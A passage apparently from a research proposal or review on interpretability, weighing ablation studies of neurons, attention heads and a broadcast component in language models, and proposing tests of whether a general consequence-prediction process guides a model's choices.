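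The study wasn't designed to test consequence prediction, however, and it could have missed part of a general process. In a pair such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, both prompts require addition, so a neuron that is equally active whenever the model adds gets an importance of zero. The method would also miss a neuron that starts the process of working out what an action leads to, but it should still have found neurons that represent the result, since the results differ. Han and colleagues also analysed only feed-forward neurons, so their results would not show a shared process in the attention heads. An older finding gives little reason to expect one there. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports that the heads GPT-2 small uses to weigh known facts against contrary statements in the prompt differ from subject to subject, although GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

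Two other studies have used parts of the design. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) located units that language models use to reason about other people's beliefs. Disabling these units lowered accuracy on questions about beliefs more than disabling control units did. The study also measured the effect on understanding implied meaning and on general language tests. Comparing effects across tasks in this way is the right kind of comparison, but all the tasks concern language and people.

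*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tested a component that broadcasts information to the rest of a language model. On questions that require combining information, disabling it reduced the number of correct answers by 205 to 293 in each run. The original sets had 512 questions each. On questions that the model could answer locally, the number of correct answers changed by at most 17 when the researchers set the broadcast to zero or to an average value, but fell by up to 76 when they replaced it with the broadcast from an unrelated case. So a shared component for combining information is possible, at least in the models they tested. The last result also matters for the proposed experiment, because it shows that inserting misleading information can look like damage to a general process.

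Researchers should run the experiment both with and without written reasoning. If a general process exists only in the text, disabling parts of the network might never reveal it, because each step could use different neurons. To test for such a process, researchers would have to change the predicted consequence in the model's reasoning, delete everything after it, and see whether the model chooses a different action. If it did so in every subject area, the written predictions would be guiding its choices. Disabling components while the model writes would show whether the same components produce those predictions in every subject area.
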